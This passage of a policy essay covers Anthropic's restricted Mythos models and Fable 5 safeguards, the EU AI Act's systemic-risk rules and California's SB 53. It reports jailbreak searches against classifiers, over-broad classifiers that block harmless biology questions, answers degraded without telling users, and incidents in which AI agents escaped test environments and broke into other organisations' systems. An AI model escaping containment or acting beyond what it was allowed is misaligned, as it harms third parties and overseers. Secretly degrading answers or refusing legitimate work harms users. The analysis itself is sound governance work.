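On this evidence, a temporary restriction was reasonable, mainly because of exploitation, but a permanent one would be hard to defend. If the trend continued, other models would reach Mythos Preview's level about seven months after April, in November 2026 (between July 2026 and May 2027 on the wider interval). Open-weight models would probably follow some months later, and withholding Mythos Preview would then protect very little.

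The test also begins to fail here, because the alternatives to a model change within months and an answer from April may be wrong by July. As with the companies' own marginal-risk rules, each risky release also raises the baseline against which the next is judged. The six steps deal only with risk, but anyone deciding whether to release a model must also consider the benefits, including the flaws that defenders outside Project Glasswing would have found and repaired.

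### Claude Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

In April Anthropic said it would need better safeguards before it could offer such a model to everyone. On 9 June it decided it had them and launched Claude Fable 5. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, the same model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

Fable 5 uses separate AI systems called classifiers to check for misuse. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model by training another on its answers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies instead and the user sees a notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the most dangerous requests. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, as intended.

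Anthropic reported that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Most of the sessions they interrupt are probably harmless, because attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 session in 1,000 is an attack, and that the classifiers catch 99% of attacks and 4% of everything else. In 100,000 sessions, they would interrupt 99 attacks and 3,996 harmless sessions, so about 98% of the interruptions would affect legitimate users. Those interruptions may be justified if one attack can shut down a hospital, but readers can't judge that if the developer reports only the 5% figure.

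The safeguards also affected some users more than the average. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist could pay for Fable 5 and rarely get its answers on biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company began with a very broad classifier because the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone while it built a narrower one. Biologists were no worse off than in May, when Opus 4.8 was the best model Anthropic offered to the public, but they missed an improvement that most other customers got.

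Anthropic handled questions about building cutting-edge AI differently. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 gave degraded answers to them, at first without telling the user. Anthropic's explanation, which Willison reproduced, was that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and quicker to build. Anthropic then called the choice "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to notify users every time. Willison wanted it to drop the restriction altogether. Users who don't know about a restriction can't object to it, and may spend days looking for the fault in their own work. People who build advanced AI are also often Anthropic's competitors, so this was the safeguard that most needed an explanation from the start.

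### The government suspends Fable 5

Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both new models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut them off for all customers to ensure it complied. The government feared there might be a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*.

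At the launch, Anthropic had reported that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on any request, and found none. It added that the British institute had made some progress towards one. The safeguards could still have a narrow gap despite that result, just as the medicines assistant could pass every test in a run and still be defeated by a single wording.

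The government lifted its order on 30 June, after Anthropic added new protections against a risk that Amazon researchers had identified. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that CAISI, the American testing centre, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That makes the order harder to understand, because CAISI belongs to the department that issued it. Even strong safeguards can have one serious gap, but customers who lost the model for more than two weeks had no way to tell whether this gap was serious enough to justify the order.

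Fable 5 was also more restricted when it returned. Anthropic conceded that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. *Fable’s return and fallout* describes complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions too.

Anthropic's announcements describe ways to apply for wider access, but no way to appeal a blocked request or a rejected application. Security professionals can apply to a verification programme, which has offered three levels of access since October. Anthropic also planned a programme for a small number of biology researchers. These programmes are useful to someone with an employer and a regular need for access, but a student with one blocked question about cell biology can only rephrase it or ask another company's model.

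### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic has published some of the weaknesses its models found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two advances that did not affect any system in use. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged other advances that they would not publish.

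VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that in the summer OpenAI and Anthropic, and to a lesser extent Google, told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects the government's own. On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. A day later, neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed this, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reported a request to pause but could not establish whether all the companies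 had complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that by 8 December the agency was disputing such accounts.

The official warnings were also confusing. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own statement the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

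The companies responded on 5 December with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They said each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which are methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, name the affected methods or explain how they had found the weaknesses.

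Outsiders cannot apply the marginal-risk test to this case because they would need evidence of what the discoveries let an attacker do, and even naming a weakened method would tell attackers where to look. The silence also led to speculation, which Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, described as increasingly dire, including fears that much of the banking system was days or weeks from being vulnerable.

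However, most organisations can act without the missing evidence, because the remedy is to move to post-quantum methods whichever older method turns out to be weak. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027. That is some evidence that they believe what they say, since moving sooner is expensive, although they would have had to move eventually. But a bank would need more detail to decide which of its systems to move first.

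### Goldwasser on disclosure and research

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues that companies should be careful about what they disclose but should not slow the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts that people may need time to assess a threatening discovery and prepare for it. But cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed, so less research would give everyone less reason to trust it. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of companies. If American researchers stopped, adversaries could still find the same weaknesses.

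This last argument is weaker when the concern is theft, which VandeHei reports was one of the officials' fears, because China cannot steal work that nobody has done. If American companies are well ahead, a pause of a few months could also give everyone else time to replace vulnerable systems.

The best reply to the officials is that the same kind of research also tests the post-quantum methods meant as replacements. On 30 November, Anthropic published separate findings of possible weaknesses in some of these methods. Goldwasser thinks the weaknesses do not endanger today's systems, because the attack would require quantum computing on an astronomical scale. But people about to rebuild their security around these methods need to know how well they resist AI attacks, and a general pause would have stopped that work too.

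Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the two AI companies that cited her want to continue their research, so none of them is disinterested. Readers can still judge her argument for themselves, but they have to take the withheld findings on trust.

### What needed to be secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for the details of unrepaired flaws and weakened cryptography, because a company that withholds them for too long can still publish them, whereas publishing too early can't be undone. Epoch AI's review also gives good reason to think that the danger that prompted the Mythos restriction was real.

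The companies and the government also withheld information that would have been much less useful to an attacker. Biologists were not told how often the classifiers blocked harmless biology questions, and Fable 5's customers were not told that it was giving worse answers about AI development. The government did not give Anthropic its reasons in writing. In these cases, the safety label did protect weak decisions from criticism. Anthropic's change of policy on hidden safeguards suggests that criticism works when people know about the decisions.

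VandeHei makes the more serious allegation that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime but considers it sensible because no other agency has the staff to do it. The allegation calls for some caution, since VandeHei does not name the models or the officials. If it is right, companies are working under rules that nobody else can read. There would also be no audience that could refuse to accept a threat, though even securitisation theory assumes one.

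Several checks are possible without full publication:

- **Confidential review.** Outside testers can examine a withheld model and publish their conclusions without describing an attack, as the British institute did with Mythos Preview. They should choose the version they test and announce the result themselves, including whether they think the restriction is justified. If they have to redact their reasons, they can at least state how much they removed and why.
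- **Sealed evidence.** Anthropic's hashes commit it to a fixed account of each flaw. A promised publication date would stop the account from staying sealed forever.
- **Expiry dates.** A restriction can lapse unless the company renews it with new evidence. For Mythos Preview, a first review in July would have matched the lower end of Epoch AI's estimate.
- **Stated conditions for release.** Anthropic said in April that release depended on better safeguards, and it released Fable 5 two months later. But it had not said how good they had to be. It could have set a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them and asked an outside tester to measure it.
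- **Error rates and appeals.** A developer can publish how often it blocks harmless requests in each field. It can also let someone who did not design the classifier look again at a disputed case.
- **Closed hearings.** When the evidence is secret, a government can still give its reasons in writing to the company and defend them before a judge or a legislative committee in private. That would require it to make a formal order, since a company that quietly agrees to a request leaves a court with nothing to review.

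## How the EU classifies a model as a systemic risk, and how a company can contest it

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It places further duties on the most advanced ones, which it calls models "with systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which models belong in this category and enforces the rules through its AI Office. A developer can object to the classification, but only on certain grounds and at certain times.

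### The definition of systemic risk

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of the Act's definitions, defines risk in the same way as ISO/IEC's guide for engineers. Systemic risk is a narrower idea with three parts:

- The risk comes specifically from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably damage public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
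- It can spread at scale through the value chain, meaning the companies that build products on a model and the customers who use them.

A general-purpose model that helps attackers break into hospitals could pose a systemic risk, especially if hundreds of companies have built it into their products. But a hospital's own program for reading scans could kill patients without posing a systemic risk.

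The EU's definition of systemic risk covers more kinds of harm than the British and American institutes now do. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Discrimination could therefore count, but only if it comes from the abilities of a very advanced model and can spread widely. Other parts of the Act deal with a biased hiring program built on an ordinary model.

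"High-impact" is also a relative term. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the class as models that are among the most advanced at the time or that have an equivalent impact. A model could in principle leave the class because better ones have appeared. Classification requires the developer to do more to find and reduce the risks. Because it depends on how a model compares with others, it does not mean that the model is unsafe, and it sets no tolerable level of risk.

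### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Comparing every new model with the best ones would take a lot of testing, so the Act has a shortcut. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb gives the approximate total:

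training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token of text, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |

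The smaller model would cross the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. It would also cross if later training, such as reinforcement learning, added 3.7 × 10^24 operations, because the Act counts the cumulative total. Counting this way has an advantage over measuring perplexity, which can miss what a model gains from later training.

Compute is a reasonable first filter because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and a developer knows the figure without running dangerous tests. But it measures neither the probability of harm nor its severity. If two developers train models of the same size on the same amount of text, and only one removes papers on how to make viruses more infectious, both models have the same compute figure. The figure also doesn't account for the safeguards around a model or the tools its users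 can connect to it.

Better training methods also weaken the link between compute and ability. The law firm Pinsent Masons discussed how the Chinese developer DeepSeek's work affected compute as a measure. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, from late 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. By the rule of thumb, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, although V3 competed with some of the best models of its time.

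*Systemic Risk (AI Definition)* describes the threshold as a proxy chosen for clarity rather than scientific precision. Using such a proxy is defensible as long as people can correct its mistakes. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria for this decision are in an annex to the Act and include the size of the model's dataset and its number of registered users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it should not be classified as a systemic risk.

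### How a developer objects

The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. If a company plans to train the 400-billion-parameter model at a steady rate over 90 days, the training will pass 10^25 operations on about day 25. But the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will pass the threshold, which could be before training starts. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a copy of one of the Act's explanatory notes, says this is because developers have to plan such training and allocate the computing power in advance.

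The company may include with the notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that these arguments must concern the model's capabilities. On this reading, excellent safeguards around a very capable model would not be enough. The company might instead show that training went badly and that the model is far behind the leaders in programming, biology and every other important area.

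A company that notifies the Commission before training can't yet test the finished model, which would provide its best evidence for contesting the classification. It could use results from smaller models, but these are weaker evidence that the large one won't pose a systemic risk.

The burden of proof is entirely on the company. If it doesn't prove its case, the Commission rejects its arguments and classifies the model as a systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. If a company fails to notify the Commission of a model, the Commission can designate the model as a systemic risk once it finds out.

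Only developers whose models the Commission has designated under the annex criteria can request reassessment. They can ask six months after the decision, if they have "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months to ask again.

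A model's relative position can change in six months. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. A model designated for a similar lead might be nearly ordinary by the time its developer could first request reassessment. Article 52 gives the company with the 400-billion-parameter model no right to request reassessment if the Commission rejects its original arguments, although its model will become outdated just as quickly. This difference seems hard to justify, since the same new evidence could be relevant in both cases.

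The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 does not require it to publish developers' arguments or its replies. The Commission's August 2026 announcement about enforcement mentions no contested classification. This is only weak evidence that no developer has contested one, because the public might not hear about it. If the Commission published a short summary of each decision, with trade secrets removed, other developers could see which arguments work and critics could judge whether it had been too lenient.

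The EU amended parts of the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, but the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks no changes to Articles 51 and 52.

### Changing the threshold and going to court

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. These advances could justify lowering the threshold, because better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute. They could also justify raising it, because as more companies pass 10^25, the class will include more models that are no longer among the most advanced. The Commission can also add benchmarks, and a test of what models can do would probably help more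 than another compute threshold.

A panel of 60 independent experts can also prompt a classification. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* says most of them work in universities. According to RGPD's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU or meets the conditions for classification. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires a simple majority of members, so 31 of the 60 must agree. The Commission can then investigate or designate the model, but does not have to.

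A developer can also ask the EU's courts to annul a decision addressed to it, and the courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Judges are usually reluctant to replace the Commission's technical assessments with their own, so they would be more likely to examine whether the Commission considered the developer's evidence and gave proper reasons than whether the model can help someone build a weapon. The American judges in the Pentagon case similarly separated their task from the safety question.

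### What a classified model's developer must do

Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the duties of a developer whose model is classified as a systemic risk. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

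These duties are general, so independent experts drew up a voluntary Code of Practice in 2025 with more detailed commitments. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and calls Meta the most prominent company that did not sign. The Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send non-signatories more requests for information.

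The Code's safety and security chapter requires a safety framework much like the ones companies already had, with some additions. For each main systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers, based mostly on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The signatory must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

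So the developer still chooses how much risk is acceptable, which is Singhal's complaint about the companies' own frameworks. But it must now explain its choice to the AI Office, which can investigate if it disagrees. Several of the companies had signed the Code months before Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks in December 2025, but this requirement had not yet led to precise public limits.

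Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need them if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It also doesn't need them if it searched early and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception may be important, because Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to evaluate frontier models as very thin. A shortage of evaluators should make a company more cautious about releasing a model, but under the Code the company decides how much more cautious to be.

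The Code requires signatories to review their frameworks at least once a year and to record how and why each one changed. Such a record can still omit a weakened commitment, as Zhu found the companies' public accounts did. Signatories must also send the AI Office a report on each model explaining why its risks are acceptable. They must update the report if there is good reason to think the explanation no longer holds, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. This is better than a fixed schedule alone, because a newly discovered way around the safeguards can suddenly undermine a safety claim.

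### Who can object that a model is not safe enough

The developer of a general-purpose model decides that its risks are acceptable, and the model goes on sale unless the Commission intervenes. The Commission does not certify models as safe before release, so someone who thinks a model is too dangerous has no certificate to challenge and has to persuade the AI Office to act.

| Who objects | What they can object to | How |
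|---|---|---|
| Developer above the compute threshold | The presumption of systemic risk | Arguments with its notification |
| Developer of a designated model | The designation | Request for reassessment after six months |
| Scientific panel | A concrete risk, or a model missing from the class | Qualified alert |
| Company that builds on the model | A breach of the Act by the model's developer | Complaint to the AI Office |
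| People who work with a developer | A possible breach | Confidential whistleblower tool |
| Member of the public | A breach involving an AI system the AI Office supervises | Online complaint tool |

The public's complaint tool covers AI *systems*, such as chatbots, but not the models inside them. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the model, so someone could complain that a developer's chatbot hides that it is an AI. But the duty to assess the risk of a biological attack concerns the model, and the tool was not built for complaints about that. Someone with such a complaint could still write to the AI Office or to a member of the scientific panel, but would have no right to an answer.

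Companies that build on a model have a somewhat stronger position. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for evaluations and fines, requires the European Commission to hear such a company before closing proceedings that its complaint started. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the information behind its decision was incomplete or misleading, or if the systemic risks have changed significantly. Only the Commission can use this power to revise a mistaken finding.

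Anyone other than the company will find it difficult to go to court. People can normally challenge an EU decision addressed to somebody else only if it concerns them directly and individually, and a danger shared by the whole population rarely meets that test. The people most exposed to a systemic risk therefore have little ability to contest a decision not to act on it. Some limit is sensible, because the AI Office could not investigate every concern posted online about a chatbot. Giving established research or consumer groups a right to file evidence and receive a reasoned reply would be a modest improvement.

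### Enforcement since August 2026

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could only ask developers to cooperate. Anthropic let it use the Mythos model only in June, after months of requests, according to The Next Web. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

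On paper, the Commission has unusually strong powers to evaluate models. The July regulation lets it request a model's source code and weights, and as much access as the developer's own staff have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't see what the testers do. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

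Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can then see the documents behind the findings, although only its outside lawyers and experts may read some of the confidential ones. In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, but it must do so through a formal decision based on an apparent breach of the Act. A company in Anthropic's position when the American government suspended Fable 5 would therefore have a formal decision to challenge in court.

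The AI Office may not have enough staff to use these powers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported before August that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation to expand the team supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 people by 2030.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's two hacking incidents, Foo reported on 31 July in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One was the Hugging Face break-in, and the other involved an Anthropic model that got into the systems of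 three other organisations without permission.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

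Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

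### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The companies' best defence is probably the exemption for research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks the Act's drafters did not foresee agents escaping from a test.

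A Commission official interpreted the Act differently, telling Euronews that the Commission will not enforce it "in the testing phase" but considers it enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, and Euronews noted that the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission's comparison to a virus escaping from a laboratory is a good argument for having a rule about escapes, but it does not show that the AI Act contains one.

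The Act's definitions favour Scannell. According to a table of terms from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms and other networks, a company makes a model available on the market when it supplies the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI did not supply its test models to Hugging Face in any normal sense of the word, and a model can affect the market without being on it.

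Other parts of the Act support the Commission's position. Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may come from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. A company may also have to notify the Commission about a model before training it, so the Act covers some of what happens before release. The Code's signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also accepted that they should manage systemic risks during development. Breaching the Code does not automatically breach the Act, but it would weaken any argument by either company that nobody expected it to contain its tests.

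The Commission might also avoid having to decide whether an escaped model was "on the market". Stanciuc reports that it could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Attention would then shift to whether the company had taken reasonable care, though the Commission would still have to show that the duty applied to an unreleased model.

Developers run these tests to discover dangerous abilities before release, and both companies disclosed what had gone wrong. If the broader interpretation leads to fines after such disclosures, other companies may test less or disclose less. But the Commission could penalise poor containment without penalising the test, much as a regulator can fine a laboratory for a broken seal without objecting to its research on viruses. Exempting all testing would also exclude a stage when developers sometimes deliberately reduce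 a model's safeguards, as OpenAI had done before the Hugging Face break-in. If the courts agree with Scannell, the EU will need to amend the Act to cover that stage.

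## American state laws on catastrophic risk and lawsuits over safety statements

Congress has not passed an equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so American states have written their own laws for the most advanced models. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, with a new state board to oversee them. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

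Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, although a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wrote that a state approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Scott Wiener, the senator behind the bill, replied in a statement on the California Senate website that the bill was based on evidence and that leading AI experts had helped write it. He added that the veto left companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

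Newsom said he would work with the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and others on a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The experts published their report in June 2025. California's next bill, SB 53, credits the group with "sound principles" and cites the report as a sign that models were gaining potentially catastrophic abilities (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA archive of AI laws, 2025). Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

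SB 53 still uses computing power to determine which models it covers, an approach Newsom had criticised in SB 1047. The main change is that SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose the safeguards they have chosen and follow them, whereas SB 1047 would have required safeguards.

### How much evidence a control needs

Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the marginal-risk test, and his colleagues argue for evidence-based AI policy. A rule that legislators write before anyone understands a danger may burden the wrong companies, and it can be hard to repeal once those companies have built their procedures around it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that high standards of evidence can delay action and favour those who hold the data. In AI, those are mostly the developers, who have the test results, the usage records and the first news of any accident. A company could truthfully tell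 a legislature that there is little public evidence of danger, even if that is because the company has published none.

The evidence needed to justify a control also depends on its cost. Suppose a disaster would do $1 billion of damage. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year and halves the yearly chance of the disaster is worth the money if the chance without it is above 4%, because half of 4% of $1 billion is $20 million. A reporting rule that costs $1 million a year and lowers the chance by a tenth is worth the money above 1%. Nobody knows the probabilities, but a legislator who guessed 2% should reject the safeguard and accept the reporting rule, whose reports might then show that the guess was wrong.

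This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, and it should appeal to both sides of the debate. But disclosure produces useful evidence only if someone outside the companies can see it. In his veto message, Newsom cited the US AI Safety Institute as a source of evidence-based guidance. The institute has since been renamed and has stopped publishing its research.

### What California counts as catastrophic

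SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model "will materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of "more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
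- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight"
- evades the control of its developer or user

Suppose an AI agent running without supervision breaks into a hospital's network and shuts down equipment, and 60 patients die. That harm counts because the model carried out the attack by itself and more than 50 people died in one incident. If the medicines assistant from the earlier example gave 60 people fatal doses by mistake over a year, their deaths would not count, because they would be 60 separate incidents. Even if one faulty update killed all 60 on the same day, the deaths would not count, because giving a wrong dose is not on the list.

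The words "no meaningful human oversight" also exclude some large attacks from the second category, such as one in which criminals direct a model step by step while it helps them do $2 billion of damage. Criminals using a capable assistant were a large part of the danger that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. A court might still decide that a criminal who gives an agent one instruction and leaves it to run has not meaningfully overseen it.

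The definition excludes information that people can already find in "substantially similar form" from "a source other than a foundation model". This writes marginal-risk reasoning into law, but a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a competitor's model gives the same instructions. The companies' own marginal-risk rules allow that comparison.

SB 53 also exempts lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not have settled the dispute over Claude's military uses. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

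California's final law sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths, but no study establishes that cutoff. An earlier draft set it at 100 deaths, according to a California Assembly analysis, so the final version is stricter on that point. The same draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, which the final law does not require.

### Publishing, reporting and whistleblowing

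SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million.

Each of these companies must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and comply with it. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company sets its capability thresholds, when it adds safeguards and how it uses outside assessors. The law does not set the thresholds, so the company still decides how much risk is tolerable. But if the company breaks its own rules, the attorney general can now seek up to $1 million for each violation. This gives published promises more force, but it also gives companies' lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, which are harder to break.

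SB 53 gives a company 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification. The law was in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it doesn't prohibit such a change. It also doesn't require companies to list every commitment they weaken, so the silent revisions that Zhu counted could continue.

Developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. If OpenAI had said publicly before July 2026 that its test environments would contain its models, it would have been wrong. To decide whether the exemption applied, a court would have had to consider what OpenAI's staff knew and whether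 they had good grounds for the statement.

The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The rules protect reports of a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or of a breach of the law, when made to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but not to journalists. If a company punishes a covered employee who made such a report, the employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. Other employees have to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law.

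Companies must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
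- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not have to be reported. If nobody is hurt and the losses are far below $1 billion, only deception could make it reportable, and breaking out of a test environment does not always involve deceiving anyone. A September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly lists the amendments that narrowed the bill, including one that limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". That limit spares companies some paperwork, but the state loses information about near misses that could help it prevent the first serious accident.

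The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised yearly summary, so a researcher may learn how many incidents there were but not which company had them. Members of the public can also report incidents, but only the attorney general can sue for the fines. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the section on fines names only large developers.

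By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It can recommend changes, but the legislature has to make them. The required review does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk", so the state must regularly reconsider which companies the law covers but does not have to reconsider which harms it covers.

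### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois use California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks that New York and California require identical, although New York requires companies to describe their procedures "in detail".

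| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
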